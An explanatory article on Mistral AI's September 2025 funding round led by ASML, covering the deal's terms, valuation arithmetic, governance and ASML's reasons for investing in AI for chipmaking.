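# Mistral AI's €1.7 billion funding round led by ASML

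## Mistral AI and ASML before the deal

On 9 September 2025, Mistral AI, a French company that develops AI models, announced that it had raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits onto silicon chips, announced the same day that it was investing €1.3 billion of that for a stake of about 11% (ASML, 2025). The two companies also agreed to work together on AI for ASML's products, research and operations.

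Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, a little over two years before the deal. Mensch, who became chief executive, came from Google DeepMind, while Lample and Lacroix had worked on large models at Meta. Mensch and Lample had studied at the engineering school École Polytechnique, which celebrated the deal in *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). Lacroix graduated from the École Normale Supérieure.

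### What Mistral sold by the summer of 2025

Mistral's basic product is the large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to write, summarise, translate and code. It learns by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers. Mistral made its name with open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run under licences that vary in what they allow. Anyone could download its first model, Mistral 7B (September 2023, 7.3 billion parameters), for free and use it for any purpose, including a commercial one.

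Licence terms vary a good deal between Mistral's own models. Researchers could download Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) for free, but businesses had to buy a licence. In June 2025 the company released two reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. It made Magistral Small open to everyone and kept the larger Magistral Medium closed. Mistral seems to offer free models to attract developers, some of whose employers later pay for a bigger model or for help running it.

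Mistral launched Le Chat, its counterpart to ChatGPT for general users, in February 2024 and released a phone version a year later. The name is French for "the cat" and a pun on the English word "chat". Invezz (2025) reports that Le Chat had more than a million downloads within two weeks and ranked first among free iPhone apps in France, figures that must refer to the phone version. In January 2025, Mistral also signed a deal with the news agency AFP that lets the assistant use AFP's articles in six languages (Fortune, 2025).

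In May 2025, Mistral AI's *Introducing Le Chat Enterprise* (2025) presented a version of Le Chat for companies. The product searches a firm's own files and email, and employees can use it to build small automated helpers without writing code. A customer could run it in Mistral's cloud, in a cloud of its choice, or on its own machines. With the last option, which Mistral calls self-hosting, the software runs entirely in the customer's environment, so a bank or an arms manufacturer need not send its documents elsewhere. Self-hosting does not require open weights, though people often confuse the two. Le Chat Enterprise used Mistral Medium 3, a closed model that could not be freely downloaded, but Mistral would still install it on a customer's premises.

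In June 2025, Mistral also announced plans to rent out computing power. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) describes a service that would offer customers tens of thousands of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. Customers could take anything from bare servers to a fully managed system, and Mistral pitched the service as an alternative to American and Chinese cloud providers. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* gives the site as Essonne, south of Paris, and the equipment as 18,000 Nvidia chips. The Decoder described the platform as if it were already running, but ActuIA gave 2026 as the planned start, so the service was still only planned when investors backed Mistral in September 2025.

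Ten organisations joined that plan as launch partners. Most were French, and several were very large, including the bank BNP Paribas, the telephone company Orange, the railway SNCF, the defence and electronics group Thales, and the water and waste company Veolia. Mistral thanked them for their support but did not say what any of them had agreed to buy. The €100 million partnership that the shipping company CMA CGM had signed with Mistral in April 2025 was a firmer sign of demand. In May, Mensch told journalists that business had tripled in 100 days, especially in Europe and elsewhere outside the United States, according to Verdict, citing Reuters. He gave no starting figure, and a young company's business can triple quickly from a small base.

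### How a funding round works

Mistral's revenue had not covered the cost of this work. Training a model is expensive, and the money is spent before any customer pays to use it. Mistral had covered the cost by selling shares in rounds. The first round is usually called the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, Series B, Series C and so on.

Take an invented software company, Halyard. It has issued 8 million shares to its founders and early backers, and it has promised its staff options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now, on another 1 million. Halyard wants €10 million. An investor looks at the business and agrees that it is worth €90 million as it stands. That is the pre-money valuation. Spread over 9 million shares and options, it gives a price of €10 a share, so Halyard creates 1 million new shares and sells them for €10 million. The post-money valuation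 is the first figure plus the new cash:

€90 million + €10 million = €100 million

The new investors' stake is the new money divided by the post-money valuation, which comes to 10% here. If Halyard had accepted a lower pre-money valuation of €40 million, the same €10 million would have bought 20%.

Several investors usually take part in a round. The lead investor negotiates the price and terms, and often puts in the most money. Suppose the lead in Halyard's round pays €8 million for 800,000 shares and two others split the rest on the same terms. Halyard has 9 million shares after the round, so the lead owns 8.9%. If the staff used all their options, there would be 10 million shares and the lead would own 8%. This lower figure is the lead's fully diluted share, which is an owner's percentage calculated as if every holder of an option or a convertible right had already turned it into shares.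 It is the more cautious number for an investor to quote, and ASML quoted its share of Mistral on this basis.

A funding round dilutes shareholders who don't buy new shares. A Halyard founder with 4.5 million shares owned half the company, fully diluted, before the round and owns 45% after it. At €10 a share, the holding is worth €45 million both before and after, because the founder now has a smaller part of a company with €10 million more in the bank. Dilution at a fair price reduces a founder's voting power and claim on future growth. If the price is too low, dilution also transfers some of the founder's existing wealth to the new investors, and if it is too high, the new investors lose money.

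A post-money valuation, which is easy to mistake for the amount investors paid, applies the price of the newest shares to all of a company's shares. Investors in Halyard paid €10 million. The other €90 million of its valuation is the value of the older shares at the new price, though nobody offered to buy them.

Investors also differ in what they want. A venture capital fund manages other people's money and has to return it with a profit, so it cares about how much it can eventually sell its shares for. A strategic investor is an operating company that buys shares partly to benefit its own business. It may want a supplier to survive, a product to suit its needs, or early access to information about a technology. It can rationally pay more than a fund would if it expects to earn back the difference elsewhere, so the price it pays is weaker evidence of what the shares are worth to anyone else.

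### Mistral's earlier rounds

Mistral had been through this process three times before September 2025. Orrick (2025), the law firm that has advised the company since its founding, lists the amounts:

| Round | Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | June 2023 | €105 million | about €240 million |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385 million | €2 billion post-money |
| Series B | June 2024 | about €600 million | €5.8 billion post-money |

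Accounts of the Series B differ. Mistral's lawyers put it at €600 million in Orrick's *A Milestone in Generative AI Investment* (2024), while the investors' lawyers put it at €595 million in Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €595 Million Series* (2024). Neither firm mentioned that part of the money was a loan. Coverager's *Mistral AI raises €600 million* splits the total into €468 million of equity and €132 million of debt. The *Mistral AI* page of startups.one.gob.es, a Spanish government directory of start-ups, gives the same split. Both may well draw on the same announcement, so their agreement is weak confirmation. But Invezz also describes the round as a mixture of equity and debt, and no source contradicts the split.

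A little over a fifth of the €600 million Series B was borrowed. Lenders receive interest and repayment, but ordinarily no shares. Investors paid €468 million for shares at a post-money valuation of €5.8 billion, which gave them about 8.1% of Mistral. If they had paid the whole €600 million for shares, they would have taken 10.3%.

Microsoft made a smaller investment in Mistral between the lettered rounds. In February 2024 it announced a partnership that gave Mistral access to its Azure data centres, and it invested $16.3 million (about €15 million) in convertible form, according to Invezz. A convertible gives the investor a right to shares later in return for money now. Until Microsoft used that right, its shares would not appear in a count of issued shares, but a fully diluted count has to include them.

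Together, the three earlier rounds and Microsoft's money come to about €1.1 billion, or €973 million without the debt. The Series C alone was larger than that, and ASML, a machine manufacturer, led it in September 2025. Operating companies had invested in Mistral before, and Coverager's list of Series B investors includes Nvidia, Cisco, IBM and the investment arms of Salesforce and Samsung. But venture investors had set the terms, with Andreessen Horowitz leading the Series A and General Catalyst and DST Global leading the Series B.

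### ASML

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture of the Dutch electronics company Philips and is based in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven. It sells chipmakers the equipment for lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light.

ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes how lithography fits into chipmaking. The chipmaker lays a thin film on a wafer, a disc of silicon, and coats it with a light-sensitive layer. The lithography machine shines light through a blueprint of the pattern, or reflects light off it, then shrinks and focuses the image and projects it onto the coating. It shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. The factory bakes and develops the wafer to fix the pattern, etches away the unwanted material with reactive gases and removes the remaining coating. These steps complete one of the chip's many layers, and the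 whole process can take six months.

How small the pattern can be depends on a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest structure the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers the other factors engineers can tune in the process. To print finer detail, a manufacturer can shorten the wavelength or enlarge the aperture. The most advanced deep ultraviolet machines use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use about 13.5 nanometres. ASML's newest EUV machines also raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the formula makes the smallest printable structure 40% smaller if nothing else changes.

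ASML has no competitors in EUV lithography, though it has rivals in deep ultraviolet, chiefly Canon and Nikon of Japan. This is mostly because EUV took so long and cost so much to develop. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely precise mirrors. ASML started studying the method in 1997, joined an American consortium that was developing US government research on it, and had a commercially viable machine only in the late 2010s. During that time it bought Cymer, a manufacturer of light sources, and relied on the German company Carl Zeiss for optics. A competitor would have to repeat most of this work. China may be trying to do so. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype, with working chips expected between 2028 and 2030.

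ASML could not easily pay for that development alone, so in 2012 it sold 23% of itself to its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung. Intel put up $4.1 billion and took 15%. All three wanted the machines built, and TSMC's engineers worked closely with ASML's to get them running. ASML had therefore benefited from strategic investment thirteen years before it invested in Mistral.

The same three companies are still among ASML's customers, as is the Korean memory manufacturer SK Hynix, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Some of these firms make logic chips, which process data, others make memory chips, which store it, and Samsung makes both. Few of the machines stay in Europe. ASML's *Tax Report 2025* puts sales at €28.1 billion in Asia, €4.1 billion in the United States, and €0.5 billion in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, less than 2% of the total. Customers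 in China alone accounted for 29.1%. ASML lists its dependence on a few large buyers as a business risk.

ASML had sales of €32.7 billion and net income of €9.6 billion in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. It sold 327 lithography machines, 48 of them EUV, and earned a quarter of its revenue from servicing and upgrading machines. It spent €4.7 billion on research and development, returned €8.5 billion to shareholders, and ended the year with €13.3 billion in cash and short-term investments.

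That last figure is what remained after ASML paid €1,302.2 million for its Mistral shares. The payment equaled about seven weeks of ASML's net income for the year and exceeded all the money Mistral had previously raised.

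## What was agreed in September 2025

### How the deal came out

The earliest press reports of the round did not mention ASML. *Mistral in Talks With MGX, Others to Raise Up to $1 Billion* (Bloomberg Law, 9 July 2025) reported that Mistral hoped to sell up to $1 billion of shares to several investors, but named only MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. Mistral was also discussing loans of hundreds of millions of euros with French lenders, including the public investment bank Bpifrance, which already owned Mistral shares. The talks were at an early stage, and Bloomberg could not yet give a valuation.

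The Financial Times reported on 1 August that Mistral was seeking $1 billion from MGX and venture capital firms at a valuation of $10 billion, according to Reuters' *Mistral in talks with VC firms, MGX to raise funds* (2025). At the exchange rate Reuters used in September, €0.85 to the dollar, that is about €850 million at a valuation of €8.5 billion.

By early September the reported figures had risen, and Bloomberg reported a €2 billion round at a €12 billion valuation. On 4 September, Leprince-Ringuet (2025), in *Mistral set to close funding round at €11.6bn valuation*, cited two sources who put the post-money valuation at €11.6 billion, and added that a strategic investor would lead the round, not a Middle Eastern sovereign wealth fund. Three days later, Vinn and Cherney (2025), in *ASML becomes Mistral AI’s top shareholder after leading latest funding round*, identified that investor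 as ASML. Their sources said ASML would invest €1.3 billion of a €1.7 billion round, at a pre-money valuation of €10 billion.

ASML and Mistral announced the deal on Tuesday 9 September, and nearly all of this proved right. Vinn and Cherney had converted the €10 billion pre-money valuation into $11.7 billion, and two days later Mistral announced a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion. The figures match by coincidence, because the euro was worth about $1.17 and the new money was 17% of the pre-money valuation. In dollars, the post-money valuation was nearly $14 billion.

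The round had doubled in size since the summer, and ASML's part alone was larger than the whole sum Mistral had been seeking in July. The other investors put in €400 million between them, less than half of the original $1 billion. The press reports don't show whether they put in less to make room for ASML or whether Mistral never had offers for the full amount. MGX was not among the investors, although it remained Mistral's partner in a planned data-centre campus near Paris. The announcement did not mention the loans either.

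Mistral's valuation also rose between August and September, but the size of the increase is unclear because Reuters did not specify whether its August figure of $10 billion included the new investment. If it did not, the comparable September figure is €10.0 billion, a rise of about 18%. If it did, the comparable figure is €11.7 billion, a rise of about 38%.

### Who bought shares, and what else ASML signed

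Mistral's statement, which Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) reproduces, lists seven investors besides ASML. They are the venture investors Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, General Catalyst, Index Ventures and Lightspeed, along with Bpifrance and the chip designer Nvidia. Mistral did not disclose how much each invested, but their investments averaged under €60 million, less than a twentieth of ASML's contribution.

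ASML was the only new investor named in the statement. The other seven already had shares in Mistral and were buying more at the new price. The statement mentions DST Global separately from the six it calls "existing investors", but Orrick, Mistral's law firm, counts DST as an existing investor too.

ASML also signed a long-term collaboration agreement with Mistral. According to ASML's announcement, the two companies would "explore the use of AI models" in ASML's products, research and operations, and might later do joint research. The announcement includes no targets, deadlines or minimum spending. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the arrangement went beyond the usual relationship between supplier and customer.

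The partnership agreement and the share purchase are legally separate, and either could in principle have been made without the other. Many of Mistral's customers licensed its models without buying a stake in the company. ASML said it was investing to support Mistral's development and to reinforce the long-term benefits of the partnership, which explains the link between the two only in general terms.

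### The seat on the Strategic Committee

ASML announced that it would get a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, rather than the board seat Vinn and Cherney's sources had expected. It said the seat would give it "an advisory role in Mistral AI's future strategy and technology decisions". Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer since 2018, took the seat in 2025, according to *Corporate governance*, a chapter of ASML's annual report for that year.

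How much this differs from a board seat depends on Mistral's legal form. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée* (SAS), or simplified joint-stock company. The traditional French form for large companies, the *société anonyme*, must have a board, and the law fixes much of what the board does. An SAS needs only a president, who represents the company and can sign contracts for it. The French Commercial Code leaves most other management questions to the company's statutes, where shareholders set its internal rules. Shareholders must still take some decisions collectively, such as issuing new shares, merging with another company or approving the annual accounts, but for most of these the statutes set the required majority and how many votes each share carries.

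French law attaches no fixed powers to a "strategic committee". At many start-ups, the president needs the committee's consent for certain decisions, such as adopting the budget or taking out a large loan, so the committee works much like a board. At others, the committee meets a few times a year and offers opinions. ASML's use of the word "advisory" suggests that Mistral's committee is the second kind, or at least that ASML's seat carries no veto.

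If so, Dassen can see what management shows the committee, question the founders about it and argue for a different course. He would probably learn of new models and large investments before the public does, which is useful to ASML because it plans to build Mistral's software into its machines. He could not stop Mistral from dropping a product that ASML relies on or from selling to one of ASML's competitors, and he could not remove Arthur Mensch as chief executive.

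ASML may have other rights. Investors in a round like this one normally sign a shareholders' agreement, a private contract separate from the company's statutes. It can give a large investor a veto over particular decisions, such as changes to the rights of its own shares, without involving a committee. ASML supplied three quarters of the money, so it would be a little surprising if it had not asked for a right of this kind, but neither ASML nor Mistral announced one.

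### Who controls Mistral

Mistral said in September 2025 that its founders together retained majority control, according to AFP, and that the round reaffirmed the company's independence. The remark about independence followed months of rumours that Apple might try to buy Mistral, and Mensch had repeatedly said that the company was not for sale. After the Series B, he had described Mistral as still entirely under the founders' control, according to cafetech's *Mistral AI au sommet de la French Tech*.

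Majority control doesn't necessarily mean owning a majority of the shares. Two days after the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Mistral's Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025) reported that each founder owned at least 8% of the company and was worth $1.1 billion. That is almost exactly 8% of the $13.7 billion valuation Bloomberg used, so the estimate appears to be based on the minimum stake. On these figures, the three founders together own at least 24%, and possibly a good deal more.

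The earlier rounds give a rough upper limit. If the seed round's valuation of about €240 million was a post-money figure, the people who owned Mistral before that round kept 56% of it. The Series A then left them with 81% of what they had, the Series B with 92% and the Series C with 85%:

0.56 × 0.81 × 0.92 × 0.85 ≈ 0.36

If the €240 million was instead a pre-money figure, the early owners kept 70% after the seed round, and their final share is about 44%. Both results include everyone who had a claim on shares before the first round. Options granted to staff since then would lower both figures. The calculation also treats all the money in the first two rounds as payment for shares, so if some of it was a loan, as in the Series B, the early owners kept more.

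So the founders probably own less than half of Mistral and control it some other way. The simplest way would be through shares with more than one vote each, which an SAS can create in its statutes. ASML's 11% of the shares would then carry less than 11% of the votes.

The same numbers cast some doubt on the claim that ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder. Vinn and Cherney called it the top shareholder, and *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder*, a Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today, used the phrase "main shareholder". If the three founders own most of that 36% to 44% in equal parts, each could own more than ASML. Reuters may have meant the largest outside investor, which is more plausible.

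In May 2026, Mensch testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. He said that Mistral's venture capital investors together held less than 30% of the company, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He also said that Mistral wanted to remain independent and eventually list its shares. An SAS cannot list its shares on a regulated stock exchange, so Mistral would first have to change its legal form or list through a different company. Either would probably mean a proper board, and ASML would have to negotiate its place on it.

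### The arithmetic of the round

Mistral AI raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion. The main figures for the round follow from these three published amounts. Latham & Watkins, which acted for two of the investors, confirms in *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2025) that the valuation was post-money.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
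| Pre-money valuation | €11.7 billion − €1.7 billion | €10.0 billion |
| ASML's share of Mistral | 1.3 ÷ 11.7 | 11.1% |
| ASML's share of the money raised | 1.3 ÷ 1.7 | 76% |
| New shares of the other seven | 0.4 ÷ 11.7 | 3.4% |
| All shares sold in the round | 1.7 ÷ 11.7 | 14.5% |

The 11.1% matches ASML's own figure of approximately 11% on a fully diluted basis. The 14.5% is the stake in Mistral sold in this round. The eight investors own more than that in total, because seven of them already held shares.

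Mistral's valuation doubled in a year, as AFP noted, from €5.8 billion after the Series B to €11.7 billion. Series B investors had not doubled their money, because €1.7 billion of the increase was cash raised by selling new shares.

An invented number of shares makes this easier to see. Suppose Mistral had 100 million shares after the Series B, counting options and convertible rights. At a valuation of €5.8 billion, each was worth €58. Just before the Series C the same 100 million shares were worth €10.0 billion, or €100 each. Mistral then created 17 million new shares at €100 and sold 13 million of them to ASML. It ended with 117 million shares worth €11.7 billion. The company's valuation rose 2.02 times, while the price of a share rose from €58 to €100, or 1.72 times:

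€10.0 billion ÷ €5.8 billion ≈ 1.72

The result doesn't depend on the real number of shares, but it does assume that the number stayed the same between June 2024 and September 2025. It probably grew a little, because Mistral was hiring and start-ups usually promise new staff options. If the fully diluted total had risen by 5% before the Series C, to 105 million in the example, each share would have been worth about €95 and the price would have risen 1.64 times. The calculation also assumes that a Series C share is worth the same as an older one, which may not be true if the new shares came with better rights.

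### Did all the money go to Mistral?

Investors in a funding round sometimes buy part of their stake from founders, employees or early backers, which is called a secondary sale. The cash goes to the seller rather than the company, and the number of shares stays the same. Companies often include secondary sales in a round's headline amount, so it is worth checking whether Mistral's €1.7 billion includes any.

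A secondary sale would raise the pre-money valuation but leave the 11.1% and the 14.5% unchanged, because the same money buys the same fraction of the company whoever sells the shares. If €300 million of the €1.7 billion had gone to existing shareholders, €1.4 billion would have been new money, and the pre-money valuation would have been €10.3 billion. The share price would then have been 1.78 times the Series B price, existing shareholders would have been diluted less, and Mistral would have had €300 million less to spend.

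The two valuations are the best evidence against this. Vinn and Cherney's sources gave a pre-money figure of €10 billion before the announcement, and Mistral gave a post-money figure of €11.7 billion afterwards. The difference is exactly €1.7 billion, which rules out a large secondary sale or a large loan, like the €132 million of debt in the Series B, because neither adds to the post-money valuation.

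The test is imprecise because the anonymous sources who say "10 billion" may be rounding, which could easily hide a secondary sale of about €50 million. Neither company explicitly said that the whole sum bought new shares, but Mistral described the €1.7 billion as money it had raised for research, and nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone sold existing shares. All or nearly all of the money probably went to Mistral.

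### ASML's payment

ASML's annual report for 2025, published on 25 February 2026, lists a cash outflow of €1,302.2 million for the investment in Mistral announced in September 2025. ASML therefore paid before the end of that year, but the companies did not give the date. Bloomberg wrote on 11 September that Mistral was still completing the round, so the payment may have followed some time after the announcement. ASML does not explain the extra €2.2 million over the announced €1.3 billion. It could be fees, or part of the price that the announcement rounded off.

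The investment was large, but ASML could comfortably afford it. It was equal to about 12% of the company's 2025 free cash flow of €11.0 billion, or roughly six weeks' worth. Free cash flow here means cash from operations minus spending on property, equipment and intangible assets such as software. The purchase of the Mistral shares is not deducted from that figure, so the two amounts can be compared directly.

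ASML's investment in the two-year-old software company looks bigger when compared with its research spending. It equalled 28% of the €4.7 billion that ASML spent on research and development in 2025, and was more than three times the €395 million by which that budget had grown since 2024. It was also close to the €1.6 billion that ASML spent on property, plant and equipment that year, when it had 48 highly complex machines to deliver.

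The comparison has limits because ASML can sell its Mistral shares but can't recover the money it spends on research. It also did not have to make any visible cuts to buy the shares. Its research spending rose by 9% in 2025, and it increased its share buybacks by €5.5 billion, four times what it paid for its Mistral shares.

A separate Supervisory Board oversees ASML's Board of Management, on which Fouquet and Dassen sit. According to ASML's governance chapter, the Supervisory Board must approve major investments, and €1.3 billion for a minority stake presumably counted as one. Vinn and Cherney's sources said that Bank of America had advised ASML on the deal.

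### The terms that ASML and Mistral did not announce

Neither company announced which class of shares ASML bought. Investors in start-ups usually receive preference shares. If someone buys the company, the most common type lets investors take back their original investment before ordinary shareholders receive anything, or convert to ordinary shares if that pays more.

If another company had bought Mistral for €5 billion soon after the round, ASML's 11.1% stake would have brought it about €560 million as ordinary shares, less than half of what it had invested. With a standard preference, it would have recovered its full €1.3 billion, leaving aside any similar rights of other investors. The €11.7 billion valuation is calculated as if every share in Mistral were worth as much as the new ones. If ASML has strong preference rights, that figure overstates what the founders' and employees' shares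 were worth.

ASML may also have the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep its percentage stake. Such rights are common, and one would have let ASML avoid dilution in Mistral's €3 billion round of September 2026. Other common terms restrict when an investor can sell its shares, or give existing shareholders the first chance to buy them. The companies did not announce whether the deal included any of these terms.

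The announcement also contains no promise by Mistral not to build similar tools for Canon, Nikon or the makers of other chipmaking equipment, and no promise by ASML to prefer Mistral's models to those of its rivals. ASML called the partnership the first of its kind between a chip-equipment manufacturer and a leading AI company, but that description does not prevent either company from forming similar partnerships.

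The most revealing missing term is the price ASML pays for Mistral's models and engineers. Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Mistral was working for ASML, so ASML is a customer as well as a shareholder. If ASML pays €10 million a year, the contract is minor next to its investment, but at €100 million it would account for a substantial part of Mistral's sales, and some of Mistral's growth since the deal would come from its own investor. AFP reported that Mistral said it had client contracts worth €350 million a year when the deal was announced, but the report does not make clear whether these included ASML's.

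## ASML's case: better software for chipmaking machines

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, and Roger Dassen, its chief financial officer, have defended the deal mainly as a way to improve ASML's products. They argue that the company's machines depend more and more on software, that AI can make this software better, and that ASML could not develop the AI it needs on its own.

In an October 2025 interview about the company's results, Dassen said the precision and speed of ASML's machines increasingly come from software, although many people see it as a hardware company (ASML, 2025). He was referring to both the scanners that print patterns on wafers and the metrology and inspection machines that check the result. He said AI would improve these products and help ASML's engineers develop new ones sooner. On a call with investors, transcribed by the Taiwanese investor site Statementdog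 in *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), he said AI would also lower development costs and increase customers' yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work.

Each ASML machine produces about a terabyte of data a day, roughly the plain text of a million books. The day after the announcement, Fouquet told the Dutch business newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad (*ASML CEO*) that ASML's existing software and machine-learning models limited what it could do with this data and how quickly it could adjust a machine.

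ASML already used AI but had developed most of it in house, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML invests €1.3 billion in French AI firm Mistral* (2025). Dassen wrote in ASML's annual report that the company had realized it could not gain the benefits of AI without outside partners. He did not explain why, but cost is a likely reason, since training a large language model takes specialists and computing power that a machine manufacturer would otherwise have little use for.

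### Correcting errors on the wafer

A chip has dozens of layers, and each must line up with the one below, to within a nanometre or two in the most advanced chips. To illustrate the difficulty, Dassen said a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree may have huge implications.

Simple physics supports him. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree, and a standard wafer is 300 millimetres across. If it warms by a thousandth of a degree, it grows by:

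300 mm × 0.0000026 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000008 mm, or 0.8 nanometres

If the whole wafer warms evenly, the scanner can compensate by enlarging the image slightly. But the light heats the wafer wherever the machine is printing, so different parts move by different amounts at different times. So before printing, the machine measures marks on the wafer and calculates how the silicon has stretched or warped. It predicts how the wafer will move during the exposure and adjusts the wafer's position and the optics as it prints. A metrology machine then measures the remaining error on some wafers, and the software uses the result to correct the next batch.

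AI could improve the prediction. A conventional model contains only the effects that engineers have written down as equations. A model that learns from data can search thousands of sensor readings for combinations that preceded past errors. In the University of Groningen's *ASML takes a share in Mistral* (2025), Ming Cao, a professor of networks and robotics, gives temperature and humidity as examples of the settings involved. *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* (Vels, 2026) reports that ASML wants to work with Mistral on systems that tune thousands of machine parameters during operation instead of following fixed rules.

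This is also the use furthest from what Mistral was known for in 2025. Language models predict text, and they are slow compared with a machine that makes corrections many times a second. Mistral would probably have to build a different kind of model to run inside the control software, or its language models could help engineers write that software.

### Calculating the mask

A scanner copies its pattern from a mask, a plate that carries the design of one layer. At this scale, light spreads around edges and overlaps with light from neighbouring shapes, so a mask with the same shape as the circuit would print it inaccurately. Corners come out round, lines end too early, and a line in a crowded area prints at a different width from the same line on its own. Computational lithography calculates how to distort the mask so that it prints the right shape.

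The usual method is optical proximity correction. The software divides the outline of each shape into short segments, simulates what the mask would print, compares the result with the design, moves the segments and simulates again. If a line should be 40 nanometres long and the simulation gives 34, the software might lengthen the shape on the mask by 6, find that the line would now print at 39, and lengthen the shape a little more. A chip contains billions of shapes that affect their neighbours, so the calculation can keep thousands of processors busy for days.

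A model trained on earlier masks can start with a good guess, so fewer rounds of simulation are needed. ASML (2026) says it began using AI for this more than a decade ago. With Mistral, it is trying to improve the recipes, the settings and rules that control how the software corrects a given kind of pattern. Recipes are partly computer scripts, so a model that writes good code could plausibly help.

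Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, saw computational lithography as the deeper reason for the investment. But he argued that ordinary language models would not be enough, and that ASML would need models that handle both images and words, as well as models that generate images. Futurum Group's *Is an ASML-Mistral Alliance the Blueprint for European AI?* likewise describes ASML's problems as more about physics than chatbots. Mistral's success with text and code was therefore weak evidence that it could do this work, although it later bought Emmi AI, a start-up that builds AI models of physical processes.

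ASML also makes machines that inspect printed wafers with a beam of electrons, which shows finer detail than light but covers only a tiny area at a time. Scanning faster makes the image noisier. AI can clean up the image and pick out the places where defects are most likely, so the machine can scan faster and skip more of the wafer. But the cleaned-up image can hide a real defect or show one that isn't there, so engineers have to check it against slower scans.

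### Finding faults

When a scanner breaks down, engineers at the customer's factory work with a colleague who reviews the machine's data remotely. If they can't find the cause, specialists in the relevant part of the machine join them. Engineers resolve about 95% of issues locally, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Delays are expensive because ASML's main EUV model can process 220 wafers an hour.

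A language model suits this work much better than it suits wafer correction, because much of the evidence is text. An error log can run to thousands of lines, and the best description of a fault may be in a service report that an engineer in another country wrote two years ago. The model can search both and suggest likely causes, with supporting records for each. The engineer then tests the most likely cause on the machine. Mistral (2026) lists such log analysis among its first uses at ASML.

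The same data can help prevent breakdowns. If a part's readings drift in a way that has preceded failures, engineers can replace it during a planned stop. Dassen says ASML's support engineers already use AI to make preventive maintenance more efficient.

### Writing and checking code

Dassen chose Mistral mainly because its models were good at coding. Mistral's other first uses at ASML, both related to coding, are automating technical documentation and running agents (AI programs that carry out several steps on their own) to check the reliability of software and look for problems it could cause later.

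Suppose an engineer wants to change how the table that carries the wafer slows down. An agent reads the existing code, proposes a change, writes and runs tests, and tries again if they fail. Another agent could look for effects elsewhere, such as on a measuring routine that relied on the old timing. An engineer reviews the result, and the team tries it on a simulator and then on a real machine. An error costs far less to fix at the start of this process than after the software reaches a customer's factory.

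Coding is probably the safest part of ASML's case, because many companies already used AI to write code in 2025. For the same reason, ASML needed a special partner least for coding.

### Why ASML chose Mistral

Dassen also praised Mistral's focus on business customers, and wrote in the annual report that its teams understood ASML's culture and how its engineers work. Fouquet put more weight on confidentiality. ASML works with chipmakers that compete with one another, and its machines can hold information about their unreleased products. He told FD that ASML would never let its own or its customers' data leave the company. A partner therefore had to adapt its model to ASML's needs and let ASML run it internally. Mistral was willing to do this, and already did business this way.

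In the same interview, however, Fouquet said that all AI models would become similar in the long run. If he is right, Mistral's strength in coding is a temporary advantage, and ASML's lasting reasons for choosing Mistral are confidentiality and the company's willingness to adapt its models. Confidentiality alone does not explain the choice, because ASML could have run another developer's open-weight model on its own computers, though without that developer's engineers to help retrain it for lithography. Larger American companies may have been less willing to provide that help, but ASML has not said which companies it approached or what they offered.

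Some commentators suspected that French ties had played a part in the investment. Fouquet is French, and he and Arthur Mensch decided to work together after meeting at an AI summit in Paris in early 2025. Fouquet said the reason was purely business and denied that European autonomy had been the aim. Dassen's account supports him to some extent, since Dassen wrote that ASML began looking at potential partners, including Mistral, when generative AI first arrived.

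A shared nationality may well have helped persuade ASML to consider Mistral, but there is no public evidence that it was the deciding factor. ASML could better answer that suspicion by naming the other candidates and explaining how Mistral compared with them.

### Would a licence have been enough?

The investment bank Jefferies made the main objection to ASML's case in a note that FD quoted. Thousands of large companies develop products with AI models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and others without investing in the suppliers. Jefferies did not believe that ASML needed to invest in one either, and concluded that ASML's motives were primarily geopolitical.

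Jefferies is right about other companies. Mistral installs its models on customers' own machines under ordinary commercial contracts, so ASML could have protected its data without buying shares.

ASML may have needed more than a licence provides. In ASML's announcement, Fouquet said the partnership "goes beyond a traditional vendor-client relationship". The phrase is vague, but the argument for it is reasonable. A licence covers a finished model, whereas ASML wanted Mistral's researchers to spend years on problems that few other customers have. ASML could have paid for that work too, but a contract has to describe the work, and nobody knew in September 2025 which uses would succeed. Mistral might also have lost interest when a bigger customer came along. ASML's seat on the Strategic Committee should at least give it early warning of that.

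Fouquet also told FD that ASML would benefit if the collaboration made Mistral more valuable. ASML would get only its 11.1% share of any increase, so if the work added €1 billion to Mistral's value, ASML's stake would rise in value by €111 million.

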